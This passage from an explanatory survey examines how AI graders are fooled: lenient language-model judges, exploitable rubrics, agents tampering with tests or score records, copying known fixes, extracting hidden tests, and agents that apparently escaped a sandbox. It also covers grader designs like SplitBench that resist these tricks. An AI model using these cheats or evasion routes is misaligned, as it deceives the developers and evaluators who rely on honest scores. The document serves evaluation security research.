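On the first task, the faulty programs also merged intervals with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this, described what the line did and cited it as a reason for full marks. The commit-first judge compared each program with a correct solution it had written itself.

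On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations and passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. In one of the two runs, the programs also ended up passing exactly two thirds, while their scores averaged 0.99. In the other run, they recovered to passing 96% of the tests. The commit-first judge no longer rewarded programs for looking right, but it gave high scores to programs that made the same mistake as its own solution.

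As an easy precaution, Gozel recommends having the judge solve the tasks in advance and checking its solutions with hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it every time, and as an ordinary judge it passed only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Neither model solved the duration task. Three attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate well. If Opus really solves the interval task only a third of the time, the commit-first judge's perfect record on that task was partly luck.

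Gozel is founding a company, Evaluator Integrity, to assess automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in showing that they need assessing. Gozel discloses this in the paper and has published the tests and the result for every program, so others can check the counts. The experiment is small, with four short programming tasks and at most two runs of each condition. On two of the tasks, the policy wrote correct programs from the start and there was nothing to exploit.

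The same paper surveys the default settings of eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant judge configurations used commit-first judging. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the submitted answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's test. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt through a copied typing error.

Earlier evidence from human experts supports the main finding. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers and marked language models' responses. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses, using its own answer as a guide. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. When GPT-4o used an expert's answer instead, κ on the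 questions it couldn't answer was 0.83.

### Giving the judge the correct answer

If a judge can't solve a problem, developers can give it the solution. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much this helps in a study titled *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. They used a database of 45,441 experimental devices to compute the answers to 755 questions about solar cells, then had three judges mark 4,530 responses. Of those responses, 20.4% were correct.

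| Judge | False-accept rate with the correct answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.0% | 58.0% |

Without the correct answers, Opus estimated overall accuracy at 23.0%, which is close to the truth. The estimate was close because Opus accepted some wrong responses and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones, and these errors nearly cancel in Zhou's formula. The cancellation would not help much in training, which rewards a policy for finding more of the wrong answers that pass.

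Opus also accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that had queried the database, but only 6–11% of those from systems that only searched the literature. Seeing the queries and their results helped it find some faulty calculations, but it still accepted 26.0% of the database system's wrong answers. When it was given the correct answer, it accepted 0.8%.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found similar leniency in three languages. In some settings, giving a judge the correct answer reversed up to 85% of its verdicts, and the changes generally agreed with human markers.

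The reference answer given to a judge has to be right, and developers often have a language model write it. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark and found that 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. In one of their tests, judges' agreement with experts fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a subtly wrong one.

Even a good reference can mislead a judge if a question has many acceptable answers. Subramanian found that with a reference, most of the small judges tested did as well as Claude Opus on questions with one correct answer. But on a test of following precise instructions, one judge's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article made their complaints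 more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

Kumar and colleagues also let a model revise its work in response to a judge's comments. When the judge could not see the instructions the work had to follow, the share of instructions the model satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments raised the share to 87%.

### Rubrics as rewards

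Medical advice and similar work can't be graded by matching a single answer, so developers increasingly train models against a rubric. A language model, often called the verifier, checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using a language model as the verifier that graded its answers against rubrics. As a check, a panel of three stronger models not used in training applied the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models marked as unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones.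 With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the response never stated, or accepted content that was only roughly on the right topic.

A better verifier can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the policy trained on medical questions with the stronger verifier to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

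The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each experiment only once. Their panel was also made up of language models, which may miss some of the same problems as the verifiers.

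The researchers describe one warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it would have assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak verifier's score kept rising until about the end of training.

Other researchers try to make the rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of the criteria at every training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair faulty criteria before training.

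Language models now write many of these rubrics, and some of the rubrics reward dishonest answers. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One is about the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence contains no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. A response with that figure scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one that explained why no figure was possible scored 36.

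The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of the questions. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write the highest-scoring response it could, honest or not. A dishonest response scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. The range was 36% to 98% on 45 questions chosen for their difficulty. On those 45, Claude never managed to exploit rubrics based on a prepared list of what an honest answer may claim. Claude was deliberately looking for exploits, so training could find the same ones but would not necessarily do so.

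Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the difficult questions, the rate fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, though the second drop could be due to chance.

All these rates also depend on the model that decides whether a response is dishonest. Qin and colleagues changed only that model while keeping the same set of 45 rubrics and responses. The share of rubrics that counted as exploited was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models flagged every response that Claude flagged, but this doesn't prove the flags were right, because all three worked from the same prepared lists. An audit also found that some responses used as honest examples left out things the lists required.

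## Can graders that run the work be cheated?

Flattery has no effect on a programmatic grader. But when the grader runs the policy's code, that code can do whatever its environment allows, and it may share a computer with the tests, the answers and the score. The policy is often an *agent*, a language model that can run commands and edit files as it works, so it may have access to that computer for hours before grading begins.

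A programmatic grader has four main parts, each open to a different kind of cheating:

| Part | What it does | How an agent can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the work and check the results | Change or delete a test, or a tool that the tests use |
| Answer store | Holds the expected results, and sometimes a finished solution | Find the answers and copy them |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent and its code to a closed-off environment | Leave something behind that affects the grading, or get out |
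| Score record | Holds the test results and the final score | Write a false result |

An agent working on the login bug could tamper with the tests or the recorded result, but it could also find the accepted repair in the project's history and copy it. Copying the repair leaves the grader unchanged, but the result no longer shows that the agent can repair the bug on its own.

### What METR saw

METR, which tests advanced AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were cheating on its tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's cheating rates for OpenAI's o3, which were 30.4% on a set of tasks called RE-Bench and 0.7% on another called HCAST. One possible reason for the gap is that agents could see the scoring code on RE-Bench.

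According to Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, one model searched the running program for an answer the scorer had already calculated, and another replaced the scorer with one that accepts everything. Other cheats interfered with the clock the scorer relied on.

METR also tried asking for honest work. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added to the instructions | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
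|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

All these figures are multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and differences of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance. The table is good evidence that a simple request does not stop the cheating, but it can't show which wording works best.

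METR found similar behaviour in its 2026 risk report, which covered February and March. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its behaviour. The figure includes failed hacks. The model tried various elaborate ways to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Hiding the tests from the agent was not enough in that case, because the grader ran the agent's code in the same place as the tests.

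### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making an honest pass impossible. They took programming puzzles from one benchmark and repairs to real software from another, SWE-bench, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written task. In one puzzle, the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told the agents to follow the written task if it conflicted with the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated. For the software repairs, they also checked that the original, correct repair failed the altered tests.

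Each set has two versions. In the *one-off* version, a single test requires a wrong result. In the *conflicting* version, an extra test requires a different result from an existing test, so the tests contradict each other as well as the task. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

The agents cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. They also redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded, wrote code that gave different results when a test repeated the same input, or returned the expected outputs after recognising the exact test inputs. This last method leaves the grader intact, so protecting the files does not prevent it. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly.

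Wording mattered much more here than in METR's table. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The strict wording was less effective on the software repairs, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a human reduced GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents seem to respond better to an honest alternative than to a bare request not to cheat.

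Zhong and colleagues also changed the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but did not stop the other three methods of cheating.

The rates above come from tasks that no honest agent could pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) instead tested agents on 154 hard puzzles, nearly all of them solvable. Each agent could read and edit the tests and the script that ran them. On the 145 puzzles with sound tests, blatant cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers into its code on one puzzle and Anthropic's Claude Code on three, while Google's Gemini CLI altered the test file once. The other nine puzzles had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or broke the puzzle's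 own rules. On those, Codex wrote in the answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

Nine puzzles is a small sample, but the pattern matches ImpossibleBench. The agents rarely cheated when they could pass honestly, and cheated much more often when the tests made that impossible. A faulty test therefore both fails good work and rewards cheating.

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting cheating. A language model that read the finished code did best. GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known case on the sound puzzles. Checking for changed test files raised false alarms because Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after solving a puzzle correctly, apparently to tidy up. Extra tests hidden from the agents passed some programs that worked only by rough guesswork and failed some honest attempts that didn't handle a rare case. The comparison rests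 on only 12 confirmed cases of bad behaviour, and none of the agents was trying to deceive the language model that read its code.

### An auditor that solved nothing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack to measure how easily a grader can be cheated, rather than how often agents cheat, which depends on the agents. BenchJack uses a coding agent to study how a benchmark computes its scores, search for known types of flaw, and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program has to follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

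BenchJack found a working cheat for each of ten popular benchmarks and came close to a perfect score on nine. It reported 219 flaws, but the main ones came from a few basic design choices. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was that the agent and the grader shared an environment, or that the grader accepted reports from a place the agent's code could control. On two others, the agent could reach the answers, and on the remaining two, the grader executed data from the agent.

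SWE-bench's grader is partly protected against cheating. It applies the agent's repair in a fresh environment and restores the official test files before running them. But the repair can add other files, and the grader accepts the test results reported inside that environment. A nine-line file was enough to turn every reported result into a pass. One model, IQuest-Coder-V1, also found official repairs in the projects' histories and copied them. These copies made up about a quarter of the correct answers behind its published score of 81.4%.

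BenchJack's task was to cheat, so its results show what a determined cheat could do rather than how ordinary agents behave. After a coding agent patched each benchmark, almost all the original cheats stopped working, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, only four of the patches had cut the share of cheatable tasks by more than half. Three rounds of patching reduced that share to under 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them. New cheats kept appearing on benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, where the tests ran in the agent's own environment. The researchers regard these flaws as design choices that need to be undone rather than bugs that can be patched.

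### A grader with its own clean copy

A better design can make tampering useless. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. Every model tried every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. Language models read the record of every trial, and people checked each suspected case. They found attempts to cheat in 38 trials (1.3%), and no tampering with the grader raised a score.

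The grader in OWE-Bench takes only the files that the task asks for and freezes them. It then evaluates them in a separate environment with no internet access, using its own clean copy of the source code and the checking programs. A model called Inkling edited a copy of the program that collected its changes, to hide forbidden edits, but the grader did not use that copy. The final inputs are also hidden, and GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct them by guessing the random numbers used to generate them.

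Eight attempts did earn a reward, but none involved tampering. In six, the agent was supposed to write a program to turn unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models, but it submitted one that returned stored copies of the published examples. In the other two, agents kept notes outside the permitted workspace. Cole and colleagues set all eight scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points out of 100. Because this correction depended on the review of the trials, it could have missed other cases.

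The low rate of attempts can't be compared directly with the rates on ImpossibleBench, because OWE-Bench gives partial credit for every improvement. Honest work therefore nearly always earns something, and the agents seldom had to choose between cheating and failing. Isolation explains only why tampering brought no benefit.

This security took a lot of work. For each task, the developers told agents to maximise the score without doing the engineering, sometimes with the grader's source code in front of them, and three people had to approve the task. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but only 26 entered the benchmark. The developers also selected for difficulty and quality, so security accounts for only part of that drop.

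### Separating the running from the judging

Moving the tests to a clean environment does not prevent cheating if the agent's code still runs beside them. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers moved the tests this way and then repeatedly strengthened the grader. An attacker that could read the grader's code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. The tests have to run the agent's code to see whether it works, and in that design the pass or fail result was produced in the same environment.

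Their own framework, SplitBench, puts the two jobs in different places:

1. The agent works in one environment and then stops.
2. SplitBench copies the files the agent changed, from the permitted folders only, onto a clean copy of the original system.
3. For each test, or group of tests that belong together, a new environment receives the inputs but not the expected results. It runs the agent's code and returns the outputs.
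4. A separate program, which the agent's code cannot reach, compares the outputs with the expected results and decides the score.

A false report that every test passed doesn't affect this comparison, because the grader requires the outputs themselves. The third step uses a new environment so that code can't leave a file during one test that helps it in the next.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks. They then tried 429 attacks, of which the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench none. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because they admitted a converted task only if it resisted its attacks. A later test was more demanding. Claude Opus 5.5 made 360 fresh attempts to pass without solving the tasks, in half of them with the grading code but not the answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 attempts. Of the other 307, SplitBench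 rejected 243 and passed 64:

| Reason for the undeserved pass | Number |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too loose | 47 |
| The answers were already public | 12 |
| The agent's code faked the expected output | 3 |
| A mistake in converting the task | 2 |
| A flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 |

One of the three fakes shows that hiding the answers doesn't stop an agent that can work them out from the task. The task was to make a piece of software reject unsafe input. The agent left the software unrepaired, but its code took over the program that passed on the results and reported a rejection whenever the input looked unsafe. Hiding the answers would have the same weakness with the login bug, because a login attempt can only succeed or fail, and it is clear from the task that a blank password should fail. Hiding the answers works best when producing the right output takes about as much work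 as solving the task.

Converting a task took AI agents a median of just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices. Honest agents passed about as many tasks as before, and the old and new graders agreed on 98.7% of the attempts that both marked. Some tasks did not fit the design, including those that require a running service or a certain speed. The conversions also needed careful checking, since a second agent found security problems in 67 of the 180 and two errors still got through. One was an expected answer left in a comment in the grading code. Most of the software tasks kept the old method for their *regression tests*, which check that existing features still work. An agent can forge those results, but forging them isn't enough to pass the task, because SplitBench still checks the new feature by its outputs.

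Other developers separate the parts less completely. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) builds the agent's work from source and runs it under a restricted account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score. If fewer tests run than expected, the score is zero, so an agent gains nothing by preventing tests from running. *sudo L7* (2026) adds the marking criteria to the agent's environment only after the agent's turn ends.

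Developers can take the same precautions in training. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers tested each repair in a separate environment and removed later history that could expose the solution. A language model then checked the repairs that had passed for reward hacking, and those it flagged received no reward. An agent might fool that judge, but it would only keep the reward it already had from the tests, because the judge can only take rewards away.

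### Where the boundary lies

A stronger sandbox would not have prevented most of these cheats because, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, an agent that edits a test or forges a result often uses only the access the benchmark has given it. The agent's code has to be separated from whatever decides the score. But this separation also depends on the sandbox. SplitBench assumes that the sandbox holds and instructs its attacking agent not to try to escape.

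That assumption is no longer safe for the most capable agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into outside systems, apparently looking for answers. Alex Turner's worry about the Oracle's scoring machine becomes practical when agents can break into other computers. The answers may also be on computers that the grader's owner does not control.

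A grader's security boundary therefore has to cover every place that holds the answers or can change the score, and every service the agent can use to reach them. Blocking one path at a time is unreliable. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs and found that much of the cheating relied on reference solutions left in projects' histories. In their repair studies, closing the path an agent had used could leave the same answer reachable by another, so they ran new agents after each repair to see whether any got around it. A list of permitted websites has a similar gap, since it controls which services an agent contacts but not what the agent does there.

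OWE-Bench closed this gap by replacing the live internet with a stored copy of the web that predated the tasks' release. Agents searched it for solutions to the benchmark and found none. But they also could not download software, data or models, so they had to work with the tools already in the sandbox, a restriction that an engineer doing the same job would seldom face.

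## What must be specified before a machine can score a quantity?

Even a perfectly secure grader scores only what its designers told it to measure. The counterfactual Oracle's scoring machine just compares two numbers, but somebody must first choose what to forecast and decide where the true value will come from. A full specification states:

- the quantity itself
- the record from which the grader reads it
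- the time of the reading
- what the grader does when the record is missing or ambiguous
- which of these things the policy can influence

For a share-price forecast, the quantity might be one company's closing share price on a date three months away, as published by the stock exchange. The designers also need a rule for what happens if the company stops trading before then. A forecast that people read can also move the price, which is harder to deal with.

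### One support agent, three scores

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer customers' complaints. Each complaint opens a ticket, and the company wants the agent to solve the customer's problem. No record shows directly whether the agent has solved it, so the company scores the agent by the number of tickets it closes each day. But the agent decides when to close a ticket, so it can raise its score by closing tickets without solving the problems.

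The company then counts only tickets that the customer doesn't reopen within seven days. Customers can now undo a careless closure, but a repair that fails on the eighth day still counts as a success, and so does a ticket the customer has given up on. Some customers will report the same fault in a new ticket. If the grader treats this as a separate problem, the agent can score higher by telling customers to open new tickets instead of reopening old ones.

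Finally, the company asks customers to rate the agent when it closes their ticket. Customers know things that the ticket system doesn't record, but they can't yet know whether the repair will last or a promised refund will arrive. The agent can therefore earn good ratings with charm and promises. Because people are the graders again, the agent again has an incentive to sway them.

| | Tickets closed | Not reopened in seven days | Customer survey |
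|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Ticket status | Log of reopened tickets | Ratings |
| Time of reading | End of the day | Seven days after closing | Just after closing |
| Unclear case | A ticket passed to another department | The same fault in a new ticket | A customer who doesn't reply |
| What the agent can influence | The status itself | How long a repair lasts and how customers report a fault | What customers believe |

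The rule for customers who don't reply can decide the result. *The Verification Horizon* reports a similar case, in which a language model classified software engineers' replies to a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 3.5% of the replies approved of the assistant's work, 20.0% rejected it and 76.6% were neutral. Many of the neutral replies moved on to the next request. The assistant's approval rate is about 80% if the grader counts neutral replies as approval and 15% if it ignores them.

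### Several measurements of one outcome

The company could require a ticket to pass all three tests. An agent that charms a customer without solving the problem would then lose credit when the customer reopens the ticket. But a repair that fails on the eighth day would still pass. Extra measurements add little protection if the agent can influence all of them.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that manipulate several measurements at once to make a failure look like a success. One of its datasets consists of short programs that simulate a robbery. A vault starts with a diamond in it, and a robber and a protector each take some actions. Three measurements then test whether the diamond is still there: the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest one, and whether the vault's printed description mentions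 a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has changed the code that reports the other two measurements, so all three are positive even though the diamond is gone.

In this dataset's harder training examples, a fifth of the cases with three positive measurements were fakes of this kind. A detector had to find them without being told which they were. It could learn from a *trusted* set of simple examples, in which people understood every action and could rule out tampering. It then had to work on an *untrusted* set, whose actions people were assumed not to understand. The techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets, but left considerable room for improvement.

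Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their examples, but later models have tampered on their own. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes an automated review of one model's attempts at its training tasks, which found tampering with the tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the rest of the test harness in 8.3%. These attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team takes this as a sign that its protections had removed much of the benefit of tampering. Another possible reason is that the model tampered mostly on tasks it couldn't solve.

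### What the visible tests leave out

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to build an operating system. Each task came with a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which the agents could use to improve their programs. The researchers then ran a second set of tests that the agents had never seen. For a database, a visible test might check a single command, while a hidden test would combine several commands in one query. The specification requires both to work, so a correct program passes both sets. The measure is

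gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Database whose commands worked only separately | 100% | 35% |
| "Compiler" that looked up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built separately under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run. One agent built a fake compiler by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing their outputs in a 2,900-line table. It had written a real compiler earlier in the same run, but the search procedure selected the fake because it passed more visible tests.

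Claude's C Compiler shows that a gap can arise without cheating. Its developers tested it on more than 900 programs, all valid, so they never measured whether it rejected invalid ones. It failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests, nearly all because it accepted programs it should have rejected, such as one that gave three numbers to a function that takes two.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which seems too broad. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and most failures came from features that worked alone but not together. An honest but unfinished program would also show a gap, because the hidden tests are harder. The gap is better evidence of how much the visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents cheat.

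Large programs had the worst gaps. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, probably because the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide.

Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap for one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap for the C compiler by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy all the tests at once. Better tests help an agent that could do the work but had no incentive to, but they may not help one that can't do it.

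### Fixing a bug or finding the fix

Tests on the finished code don't measure how the agent produced it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A language model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to complete tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark based on real software projects. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. The agent usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

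The 63% figure overstates how much the model depended on these fixes. When Cursor blocked access, the score fell from 87% by only 14 percentage points, rather than the roughly 55 expected if Opus had needed every fix it retrieved. Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks itself and looked up the answers because they were available. Even 14 points may be too high, because the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web.

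An engineer who found a ready-made repair would usually be right to use it. Copying one is a problem only if the score is supposed to show that the agent can write the repair itself. Jain therefore advises testers to decide what behavior they want to measure, then design the environment around it. If they want to measure how well agents use a project's resources, open access to those resources may be part of the task.

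A model without web access can still give answers it has memorised. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a way to score the process as well as the result. During training, a monitor read the log of each attempt, including its commands, network use and edits, and penalised suspicious behaviour such as searching for the original fix. A language model regularly reviewed new attempts for tricks the monitor had missed, and the team added these to its list.

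| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitoring in training | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that monitoring had made the model worse. The other two rows show a large improvement, but they come from the monitor the model trained against. If the model had learned to hide some of its shortcuts, the monitor would count those attempts as clean. A separate reviewer not used in training would be a better check.

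The results of reward hacking studies also depend on what they measure. As Rogero notes, SpecBench found less reward hacking in more capable models, while Cursor found more in newer ones, with GPT models a partial exception. Both results can be right, because a stronger model writes better programs, which narrows SpecBench's gap, but may also be better at finding published fixes, which widens Cursor's.

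### When more detail doesn't help

Tests can also require things that the instructions never mention. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples from coding tasks that the Qwen Team built automatically from public projects. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to a private discussion that the agent couldn't read. Some tests checked a feature unrelated to the task, or required the agent to reproduce the original programmer's typo. These faulty tasks were much more common among the tasks that a model never solved, so a task that looks very hard may just be badly specified.

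Giving a grader more detailed instructions can make it worse. The Qwen Team had a language model inspect whole programs and score them against their specifications. Over four revisions, the team instructed the model to run the code instead of only reading it, to test the program as a whole, and not to repair the program before scoring it. The share of tasks on which the grader picked the best program rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version, which added long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures, reduced this to 59.6%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since there were only about 100 tasks, but most of the other measures got worse too.

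Detailed marking schemes also cause problems for human examiners. In vEnhance's *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024), the mathematics olympiad coach Evan Chen calls a marking scheme *exploitable* if knowing it encourages contestants to do anything other than solve as many problems as they can. Each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad is worth seven points. Under traditional schemes, solving either half of a problem might earn two points, and solving both earned all seven. Many newer schemes divide the seven points among separate items and add up the points earned.

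Suppose the two halves of a problem are worth three and four points. A contestant who solves one half of each of two problems gets six to eight points, about as many as for one complete solution. The same work earned four under the traditional scheme. Contestants can gain by collecting easy items from problems they don't expect to finish. Chen cites a 2018 problem that gave a point for proving that no number in a certain sequence could be zero. A coach who saw this would have to tell students that such remarks can earn a point.

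Keeping the marking scheme secret gives only limited protection, because contestants can learn what examiners reward from past papers. A policy trained with reinforcement learning gets far more practice and can learn which items earn points without seeing the scheme. But partial credit may also discourage cheating, as the low rate of cheating attempts on OWE-Bench suggests. If a scheme rewards only complete solutions, a policy that can't find one has more reason to fake it.

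### A proof and the statement it proves

Formal proof is the strongest case for automated grading. In Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to write formal proofs, the author writes both a statement and its proof as code. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The kernel takes only the proof as input, accepts or rejects it, and would give the same result if run again later.

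The proof's length and author don't matter. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came with 13 million lines of code. Nobody could read all of that carefully, but a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to.

Because the kernel is small, people can inspect it closely and write independent versions. Lean (2026) lists several and explains that disagreements between them expose bugs that a single version would miss. Still, in July 2026 Lean fixed a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false.

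People still have to read the formal statement, because it may differ from what the mathematician meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger *specification risk*. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena shows a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

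A mistake that makes the formal statement false would soon come to light, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since the kernel will accept a proof of it and readers may think the proof shows more than it does. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its recent mathematical results, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

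Just reading the statement can be a large task. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's standard mathematical library. The classification of finite simple groups, which says that every such group is on a certain list, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI system wrote them, and Xena reports that no one is known to claim to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that another AI system proved it. The proof rules out definitions that leave a group off the list, since the theorem would then be false, but it doesn't rule out definitions that let extra groups onto the list, since the theorem would then be weaker and still provable.

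Letting the policy choose any part of what it has to prove is risky. Lean's documentation for Comparator, a tool that checks submitted proofs against a set challenge, describes a challenge that asks whether a conjecture is true or false and leaves the solver to define the answer. The solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself and then prove that the two are equivalent. The proof is valid but doesn't establish whether the conjecture is true. A policy that writes its own statements has no reason to manipulate Lean's kernel, but it may gain by persuading people that it proved the theorem they wanted.

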